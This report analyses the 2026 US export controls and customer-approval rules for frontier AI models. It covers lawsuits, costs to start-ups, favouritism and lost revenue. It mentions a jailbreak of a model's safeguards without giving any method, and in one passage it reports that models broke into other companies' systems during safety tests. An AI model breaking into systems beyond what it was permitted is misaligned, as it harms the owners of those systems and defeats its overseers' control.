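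Legion said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company in such a fast-moving field could never catch up after a suspension. No court tested these claims. Anthropic's older models were still available, and every rival that relied on Fable 5 had lost it too, so the competitive damage would have come mainly from rivals that used other providers.

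In its complaint, Legion LegalTech claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the general rules for federal agencies. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the government from enforcing the order during the case. Lutnick was among the defendants. Anthropic was not a party and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

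Legion would have faced a serious obstacle on the last of those statutes, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that officials went beyond the powers Congress gave them, but that is usually harder to prove. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), a judge in the same court dismissed FedEx's challenge to the export regulations.

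Legion dropped its suit after Commerce lifted the controls and access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time for a federal lawsuit, and the court decided neither that question nor whether remote use is an export. If Commerce brings the controls back, the next customer to sue will have to litigate both questions from the beginning.

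Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how judges might react. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism. A divided appeals court in Washington later accepted the Pentagon's security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That dispute concerned a different law, but a customer suing over export controls in Washington, as Legion did, would have to contend with a court that has recently deferred to officials on security.

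### Notice, reasons, criteria and appeal

The Constitution's guarantee of due process might give some customers more protection than export law does. Mark and Scher explain that the government can generally satisfy it with notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. But these protections apply only when the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, a university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because, although he had hoped to stay, his contract entitled him to only that year.

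Mark and Scher apply this rule to AI developers, and it also separates two kinds of customer. A business that loses a model partway through a paid contract can claim an entitlement, as Legion did. A business that wants early access to a new model is closer to the professor. Even the first business might not get a hearing before the cut-off. Courts weigh the private loss and the risk of a mistake against the state's interest, and officials would argue that a delay would give hackers time.

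In practice, customers had very few protections in June:

| | Customer cut off by the 12 June letter | Business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None from the government | None from the government |
| Reasons | Only what Anthropic could pass on | None made public |
| Published criteria | None for imposing or lifting the controls | None |
| Appeal | No appeal within the government; a lawsuit was possible | No known appeal; no public order to sue over |

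Anthropic itself had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, so customers would be no better protected if the controls returned. Spencer Fane had represented Legion and so had a side in the dispute, but the wording it quotes from the letter supports its reading.

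The firm advises customers to seek some of this protection from their providers instead. A contract can require a provider to tell customers promptly when it receives an is-informed letter or learns that one is likely. Such a clause would have given Anthropic's customers at most 90 minutes' warning on 12 June, unless the clause also covered the earlier talks in which officials asked the company to pause.

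## Does approval make it harder for new firms to build on frontier models?

In theory, approval can deter new firms, because it adds costs and risks that established companies can absorb more easily. There is little evidence that it deterred them in 2026. The restrictions on general-purpose models lasted less than three weeks, and no start-up seems to have said publicly that it lost a customer, a launch or an investment for lack of official approval. A deterrent effect is more plausible in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has kept its strongest models off general sale since April and several large security companies were among the first to get them.

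### What approval costs a small firm

Applying for approval costs money even if the application fails. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that companies seeking trusted-partner status may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. A start-up would probably hire a lawyer to negotiate those terms and a security specialist to document its systems, while a company like Thomson Reuters already employs such people. The work is much the same whether a product has 50 customers or 50,000, so it takes up a far larger share of a small firm's budget.

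In June, getting onto the list of names that OpenAI sent to the government was probably the harder task. Nobody has reported a form that a business could fill in itself. A large customer can usually ask its sales contact at OpenAI, but a start-up that signed up on a website may not have one.

Waiting for approval also costs a start-up money, because with no product on sale it has to pay its staff from its investors' funds, whereas an established firm can go on selling what it already has. The wait could grow if providers become cautious. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", as quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

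Some selection standards exclude new firms without mentioning size. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the programme's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is an estimate of how many people depend on an organisation's software. By that measure, a three-person team that maintains a popular open-source library might qualify, but a start-up that has not launched its product could not, because nobody depends on it yet.

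Officials can also withdraw approval. When Lutnick cleared the Mythos 5 customers on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported. A business that had spent money because it had been approved could lose that money.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these costs interact. A start-up must invest $1 million to build a product on a new model, and it expects the product to bring in $2 million. Without an approval rule, it would gain $1 million. Suppose instead that it must spend $0.2 million on an application with a 50% chance of success, and that the product earns nothing without approval.

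If the start-up has to invest before officials decide, it spends $1.2 million for a 50% chance of receiving $2 million. That chance is worth $1 million on average, so the start-up expects to lose $0.2 million and should not enter. If it can wait for the decision, it risks only the $0.2 million cost of applying. It then has a 50% chance of approval, which would earn it $2 million for a further $1 million investment. That chance is worth $0.5 million on average, so after the cost of applying, the start-up expects to gain $0.3 million.

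An established firm with the same costs might expect $20 million from the same product because it can sell to its existing customers, so it would enter the market with or without the approval requirement.

| | Start-up | Established firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result if it invests before the decision | −$0.2 million | +$8.8 million |
| Expected result if it waits for the decision | +$0.3 million | +$9.3 million |
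| Chance of approval needed to break even, investing first | 60% | 6% |
| Chance of approval needed to break even, waiting | 20% | About 1% |

The timing of the decision matters more to this start-up than the cost of applying. If applications were free but it still had to invest before the decision, it would only break even. If it paid the full application cost but got the decision before investing, it would come out $0.3 million ahead.

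Approval that officials can withdraw has much the same effect as late approval. Suppose the start-up waits, wins approval and invests, but officials might withdraw the approval before the product earns anything. If the chance of withdrawal is above 30%, the start-up is better off not applying. For the established firm, the threshold is 93%.

Secret criteria make the problem worse, because a start-up that needs a 60% chance of approval cannot tell whether its chances are that high. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, went to court in September to get the framework released under freedom of information law (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). If it wins, applicants may at least be able to estimate their chances.

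A short delay does much less damage. If the start-up pays $50,000 a month in salaries, a six-month wait would use up the expected gain of $0.3 million. The 13 days between the GPT-5.6 preview and general sale would have cost it about $22,000.

The example also exaggerates the harm by assuming that a product without approval earns nothing. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout June, and builders outside the GPT-5.6 preview could use OpenAI's earlier models. If the start-up could earn $0.4 million by building on an older model after a refusal, it would break even when investing first, and if it could earn more, it should go ahead. An older model is a useful fallback unless the product doesn't work on it or customers have already moved to an approved rival with a better product.

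For many products, the main loss in June was access to a lower price. OpenAI described Terra, the middle model in the GPT-5.6 series, as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the cost. The contract-drafting request described earlier would cost 8 cents on Terra and about 16 cents on GPT-5.5. An unapproved start-up handling 100,000 such requests a month would have paid about $3,500 more over the 13 days than an approved rival of the same size, an amount that would put few companies out of business.

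### Who was on the lists?

Outsiders cannot tell how many start-ups officials approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what kinds of organisations its 20 or so customers were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 list included "major companies and government agencies". The rest of the list could include small firms, but the reports on Lutnick's letter did not reproduce the annex that names the organisations.

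More is known about the customers Anthropic chose itself. Rapid7, a security company, names eleven organisations that got Mythos Preview in April. Ten are large companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and AWS; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The eleventh is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations had access, and the Internet Governance Project (2026) describes them as maintainers of critical software infrastructure.

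On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. The new partners filled gaps in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, and many were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and meeting them is another fixed cost.

Anthropic's programme was therefore heading for about 200 partners, roughly twice as many as the government approved later that month. Nationality and foreign ties could explain the whole difference, so officials didn't necessarily remove the small partners. They approved only US institutions, whereas Anthropic's partners were spread across many countries. According to Semafor, officials also worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

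Large companies already had an advantage before officials became involved. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers when they chose early users themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. So a published list of approved customers that was full of large companies would not prove that government approval had favoured them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the names that providers submitted with the names that officials cleared.

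At least two young companies used GPT-5.6 before it went on sale. Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so OpenAI probably gave him a version before the government asked for limits in June. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, also had the model early but wrote that "we lost access", without explaining why. OpenAI may have ended his test when the government-approved preview began, which would make T3 Chat a rare named example of a start-up shut out by customer approval. But OpenAI could also have ended a routine trial.

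### A longer wait for security start-ups

These restrictions were short for some start-ups but continue for others. A company that drafts contracts can buy Anthropic's best general-purpose model today, but one that looks for flaws in its clients' software may want a version with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic still restricts. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, Fable 5.2 went on sale to everyone in November, while Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.2 for approved security and life sciences organisations.

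A new security company therefore has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which first got a Mythos model eight months ago. It also competes with Anthropic, whose Claude Security product scans code and suggests repairs. Claude Security runs on models that anyone, including a start-up, can buy, so it does not give Anthropic the full advantage of Mythos, a stronger model.

It is unclear how much of this disadvantage comes from the government. Anthropic decided to keep Mythos off general sale before any official is known to have asked it to. The company wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. The government would be more responsible for the disadvantage if it blocked customers Anthropic wanted to add, as the White House tried to do in April.

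Security is also a good reason to serve some organisations first. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects far more people than a start-up that repairs a flaw in one client's website. Every additional customer gives attackers another account to steal. Early access for defenders of critical systems will often go to large companies, even if nobody intends to favour them.

This argument is strongest for the first few weeks, when defenders need time to repair flaws before others find them, and weaker for a restriction that lasts most of a year. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and it plans to expand a verification programme that offers Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. A security start-up could benefit from that programme if it can pass the checks at a reasonable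 cost. Anthropic also predicted in June that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Established firms may lose their head start at that point, although a start-up could run out of money first.

### What start-ups and their advocates say

Groups that represent small technology companies have predicted serious harm. In the Association for Competitive Technology's *The New York Times Reporting of the White House's Interest* (2026), the association's president, Morgan Reed, warned of "massive new costs and delays for everyone building on base models" but gave no figures. He was responding in early May to reports about government review of models, more than seven weeks before officials began approving customers.

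After the June shutdown, Startup Club's *Fable 5 Shutdown* argued that the best models help founders compete with well-funded companies, because founders can use them to write code, draft legal documents and prepare material for investors, all of which once required specialists. If this is right, a start-up that loses a model may lose its means of doing this work as well as part of its product, while larger companies still have specialists. The argument is plausible, but in June founders could still do much of this work with older models.

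Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June cut-off is the closest thing to a documented loss, although no court tested its claims. Larger Fable 5 customers also lost the model, so the case is better evidence about sudden withdrawal than about a small firm failing to win approval.

The lack of other complaints is only weak evidence that approval did no harm. A start-up that can't get an important input has good reason not to tell investors, and a founder who decides not to start a company has nothing to report. Statistics on new companies and investment would be better evidence, but two or three weeks of restrictions would hardly show up in them. Older licensing regimes lasted for years, so their effects are easier to measure.

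### Do established companies gain from approval?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. An established firm may gain a great deal from a barrier to entry and will lobby for it, while each consumer loses only a little and has less reason to oppose it. When an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to regulate, economists call this regulatory capture.

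In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right warned that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They were mainly concerned about smaller AI developers, but their argument also applies to firms that build on frontier models, because a company that helps write the rules for trusted partners can favour criteria that its own customers already meet.

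OpenAI publicly objected when it had to limit sales of its new model in June. Altman also told employees that customer approval was "not our preferred long term model", according to Quartz. There is no public sign that established downstream companies lobbied for approval either, so the events do not fit a simple case of regulatory capture. Those companies could gain a reason to support approval if the list of trusted partners becomes permanent, because companies that get models early would lose that advantage if everyone got them at the same time.

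Critics also fear that officials will favour some companies for their own reasons. Vigliarolo (2026), in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying the June order could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. No downstream builder has publicly reported being refused on political grounds, but because the lists are secret and no reasons are given, a company might not know why it was left out.

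Approval can benefit established firms even if nobody intends it to. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts competitors more and raises the market price enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval costs every builder $200,000 a year, which is $10 per user for a company with 20,000 users and $200 per user for a start-up with 1,000. If fewer start-ups enter and the yearly subscription price rises by $30, the larger company gains $20 per user, as long as it keeps its customers. Nobody has measured such a price rise, and the restrictions in June were probably too short to cause one.

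Both builders in Qian and colleagues' mathematical model of AI supply chains are already in business, so the model can't show whether approval deters entry. It does suggest that less competition isn't always worse for consumers. In the model, policies that strengthen price competition between builders help consumers only when the costs of computing or preparing data are relatively high. Otherwise, lower prices can leave builders with too little reason to improve their products through fine-tuning. If approval kept new firms out and prices rose, the remaining builders might invest more in quality, but customers would still lose any products the new firms would have made.

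## Does approval favour some AI companies over others?

US officials treated AI companies differently in 2026. They forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold one back, and apparently imposed no limits on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft or Elon Musk's xAI (now operating as SpaceXAI). A single rule about models' hacking ability could explain most of the difference. But officials have kept their tests and thresholds secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they applied such a rule fairly.

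### Which releases did officials stop?

| Company | Release | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The Commerce Department barred foreign users, and Anthropic withdrew both models | National security, after a report of a jailbreak |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices asked for a limited preview | "Mythos-like" capability |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September | Officials asked for no changes, according to OpenAI | None needed |
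| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, September | Google began with a small group of cybersecurity partners | Google wanted more testing |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5, July | General sale from the start | None needed |
| Meta and Microsoft | Their own models | No known restriction | None needed |

The day after the letter to Anthropic, an administration official explained why the government had acted against only one company. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

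OpenAI's treatment two weeks later fits that rule. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The treatment of Grok 4.5 also fits, because SpaceXAI conceded that the model trailed its competitors' largest models. By the company's own figures, which the news site Forkast reported, Grok 4.5 solved 64.7% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Fable 5 solved 80.4%, and GPT-5.5, which officials had also left alone, solved 58.6%. However, a programming test is only a rough guide to hacking ability, and no independent evaluation of Grok 4.5 existed at the time.

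Cooperation with government testers does not explain which companies avoided restriction. Burg (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before release. But Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of Fable 5's release date several times and that they had not objected.

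By September, companies were limiting their own launches. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders and took part in the government's voluntary review, according to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) presents the limit as Google's decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had found nothing to change in GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). These launches look similar from outside, but a company that expects officials to ask for a limited release may propose one first.

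The restrictions in June and July gave each of the two leading companies a short advantage over the other. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Fable 5 then returned eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general sale. SpaceXAI gained little from the limits on GPT-5.6 because it released Grok 4.5 only one day before the limits ended.

### Could rival models do the same thing?

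Anthropic argued that officials had removed its product over an ability that customers could still buy elsewhere. On 12 June it named GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of capability. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5 in its later tests.

Several security specialists agreed that officials had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model built to write secure code.

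Anthropic compared what several models could do on the tasks in one report. Officials may have been worried about a more serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards, which that comparison did not measure. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so such a failure could expose much greater hacking ability than a similar failure in GPT-5.5. A minor jailbreak of a very capable model might therefore deserve more attention than a complete jailbreak of a weaker one.

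Anthropic replies that the jailbreak exposed none of those greater abilities. It also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, testers inside the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards that the department's export officials had found inadequate. CAISI's view would weaken the case for the order, although the researchers may have reached it only after 12 June.

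### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, blamed the export controls on Anthropic's conduct. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then reluctantly imposed the controls. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI fared differently partly because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic refused one.

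Sacks gave a second-hand account, which he introduced as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, Tom's Hardware reports. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat.

Both accounts imply that Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale after officials asked it to stop. They differ on whether the company had a real chance to repair the safeguards. Anthropic announced its new filter on 30 June after about two weeks of work with the government, so it could hardly have built and tested one in 90 minutes. But it could have paused sales, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

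Officials also had an earlier complaint about which customers Anthropic gave access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, after which Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One was the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This history offers a non-political reason for treating Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, although it concerns access to Mythos and not the safety of Fable 5.

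### Amazon as investor, reseller and rival

When Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also resold Anthropic's models through Bedrock and was developing competing models. Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and develop competing ones.

According to two sources familiar with Amazon, the company told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. The letter to Anthropic arrived the next evening, though BIS's Jeffrey Kessler later denied that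 a phone call had prompted it.

Amazon may simply have found something alarming and reported it. Hurting Anthropic would also have cost Amazon money. Roytburg reports that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from its stake in Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud companies about security risks.

Some analysts were more cynical. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a research firm, said that Amazon was losing the race to build frontier models and would not suffer much if the leader had a setback.

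An example with invented figures shows why both readings are possible. A customer spends $100 a month on a provider's model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 as profit and passes on $80. The provider makes $30 of profit on that $80. If the cloud company owns 15% of the provider, its part of that profit is $4.50, so the customer is worth $24.50 a month to it. Officials then order the provider to withdraw the model.

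| Where the customer goes | Cloud company's monthly profit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Another outside provider's model on the same cloud | $20 | −$4.50 |
| The cloud company's own model | $40 | +$15.50 |
| A competing cloud company | $0 | −$24.50 |

If every customer stayed on the same cloud, the cloud company would gain overall once about 23% of them chose its own model. But this leaves out any fall in the value of its stake in the other model's developer. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so even a small fall could have cost Amazon far more than it gained from customers who switched.

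The public evidence fits the innocent reading better, because Amazon warned Anthropic first and had much to lose, though some of that evidence comes from Amazon's side. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. The companies' names are not public, so some could have been Anthropic's direct competitors.

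The precedent matters more for future competition than Jassy's motives. Companies can now see that a report about a rival's model may get the model withdrawn within about a day. Companies that find real flaws should report them, and cloud companies are well placed to do so because they host and test many models. But if officials act before the developer has had time to respond, less scrupulous competitors have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a shared scale for judging jailbreaks, which could make exaggeration easier to spot.

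### Smaller developers and the unpublished framework

Smaller AI developers complained instead that they could not read the framework officials finished in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller and open-source laboratories feared the framework would entrench closed models that looked "government-approved". Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Nolan does not name the laboratories, so it is hard to judge how many shared these worries.

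Reports differ on how narrow the consultation was. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Semafor reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations, but Fortune (2026) reports that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials seem to have briefed some small companies, although many others had to rely on leaks.

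The classified threshold for a covered model also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials review any model that scores above 65 out of 100 on a secret test of hacking ability. A large developer has already submitted two models, which it estimates at 60 and 70, and officials covered only the second. It therefore knows roughly where the threshold is and can tell that its next model, at 50, will probably need no review. A newcomer with an identical model has no earlier results to compare it with.

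The newcomer must therefore plan for a review that may never happen. If it spends $5 million a month, it needs about that much in reserve to survive a 30-day wait. It may also need high-security storage and detailed access logs, which a large developer can reuse for its next model. The June order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, but officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, so a newcomer may have paid for most of the training before it gets an answer.

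Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about the process. Officials would then get the least information about the developers they were least familiar with, which would be bad for security as well as competition.

Most small developers may never face a review, since Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Nolan also notes that the exemption for open models could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles than the leaders. The secret threshold therefore does the most harm to newcomers building closed models near the frontier, which are also the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic or OpenAI.

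There is a security case for keeping the threshold secret. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) points out that a published review framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they miss. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known limit. But the article also says the government could publish who conducts reviews and how long they take without revealing the tests. A newcomer still wouldn't know whether its model was covered, but it could plan for a possible review.

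### When does discretion become favouritism?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that secret and unlimited discretion makes favouritism easy. In one hypothetical example, a president blocks one company's model but allows the release of another from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. In another, officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out its Democratic counterpart. With no published rules or disclosure, the company or party that lost out might never find out. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

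It also cites the administration's record of using federal power against opponents, and Anthropic had given officials a reason to see it as an opponent. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company wanted its contract to rule out using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Two days after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted online about throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

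Sacks denied any connection between those disputes and the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that outsiders have no good way to check this, because officials had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Without one, officials could have sent the same letter out of honest concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked.

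Some of the evidence counts against political favouritism. Sam Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, yet OpenAI had to launch GPT-5.6 under government limits nine days later. Officials had also approved 111 of Anthropic's chosen Mythos customers after the Pentagon dispute began, and lifted the export controls after 18 days. An administration determined to ruin Anthropic could have kept the controls in place longer.

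| Claim | Status | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials used a binding order against Anthropic and a request with OpenAI | Shown | Already public |
| They did so because they disliked Anthropic | Possible | Internal messages about the decision, or a friendlier company's model with the same test results left on sale |
| Officials briefed some developers on the August framework and not others | Shown by press reports | A full list of those invited |
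| The briefings helped large developers take business from small ones | Possible | Launch delays or lost contracts among developers left out |
| Officials favoured a company because of political support or personal investments | No public evidence | A decision that changed after a payment or concession, with no change in the model |

The most useful comparison would be between two companies' models that score similarly on the same government test. If officials restricted one and cleared the other, they would need to point to a difference in safeguards, customers or conduct. Only the government can currently make that comparison, because the order keeps the cyber tests classified.

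Officials' response to later incidents gives some indirect evidence of whether they favour particular companies. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Officials are not known to have pulled any of the three companies' models from sale over these incidents. They seem to have treated the three companies alike, but more leniently than they had treated Anthropic in June over a jailbreak with no known victim.

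## How much revenue do providers lose?

Government controls appear to have cost AI providers little revenue in 2026, judging by public figures. OpenAI kept selling its older models while about 20 approved customers used GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when officials forced Fable 5 offline. But Anthropic was growing so fast that it could have lost a few hundred million dollars without any visible change in its results. Longer delays would cost more, because a new model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it.

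### Why a short delay matters

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to approved customers on 26 June, put it on general sale on 9 July, and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest flagship for 69 days, and most customers could not buy it for the first 13, or 19% of that time. The same delay would take up less than 0.4% of the life of a product that stays current for ten years.

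OpenAI could have lost more than 19% of the revenue from those 69 days, because customers switch to a new model gradually as they test it and adjust their software. If daily revenue from a new model starts at zero and rises by the same amount every day until its successor appears, total revenue grows with the square of the number of days on sale. The share of revenue lost is then 1 − ((T − d)/T)², where T is the number of days between a model and its successor and d is the delay. For GPT-5.6, that is 1 − (56/69)², or 34%.

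| Days until the successor | 13-day delay, constant sales | 13-day delay, rising sales | 30-day delay, constant sales | 30-day delay, rising sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 19% | 34% | 43% | 68% |
| 180 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 31% |
| 365 | 4% | 7% | 8% | 16% |

The June executive order gives the government a preview of up to 30 days. The preview delays sales only if the model would otherwise have been ready to sell, so a company that can finish its own tests during that time might lose no revenue.

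The percentages for GPT-5.6 are probably too high. During the preview, customers could prepare to switch, so they may have moved faster once sales began. Some work could wait until 9 July, and OpenAI earned that money later. Customers could also keep using GPT-5.6 after Astra came out.

The length of the delay is uncertain too. OpenAI might have started with a small group even if officials had not asked it to, as it apparently did with Astra in September. But its talks with officials about GPT-5.6 began before 12 June, and if those talks held up the preview itself, the full delay was longer than 13 days.

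The first five days of the preview would have been a particularly good time for OpenAI to sell its new model, because Anthropic's best general-purpose model, Fable 5, did not return until 1 July. Without the limits, OpenAI could have offered its model to Anthropic's customers during those days.

### Customers kept paying for older models

While a provider waits to sell a new model, it loses only the extra revenue the model would have brought in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $100 million a day from its older models and would earn $110 million a day with the new one on sale. A 13-day delay costs it $130 million in revenue over that period. Counting all the revenue it would have earned in those 13 days would give $1.43 billion, which is 11 times the actual loss. The company also loses later sales to any customers who switch to a rival during the delay and stay there.

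The delay may have raised OpenAI's revenue from some customers. Until 9 July, an unapproved start-up that drafts contracts had to keep using GPT-5.5 instead of Terra, which is half the price. OpenAI therefore earned more from the start-up, unless it would have sent at least twice as many requests at the lower price. The effect on profit is harder to work out, because Terra may also cost less to run.

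Anthropic was in the opposite position, because its new model cost more than its old ones. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic kept Opus on sale, and a customer that went back to it paid half as much for the same amount of output. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have moved much of their work to it. Most of what Anthropic lost was probably future growth in Fable 5's sales.

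Lost revenue also overstates lost profit if the provider can save on computing. More than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses over the first nine months of 2026 was for computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Some of the machines that would have run Fable 5 could run Opus instead. If Anthropic was short of capacity in June, it could have put those machines to use quickly. It seems to have been short later in the summer, when it paid high prices for short-term computing.

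### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the suspension to investors before it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with US regulators on 26 October. Reuters had already seen a copy, and Business Standard carried its report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic described the June restrictions and warned that officials could take similar action again, which could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors, whatever the outcome.

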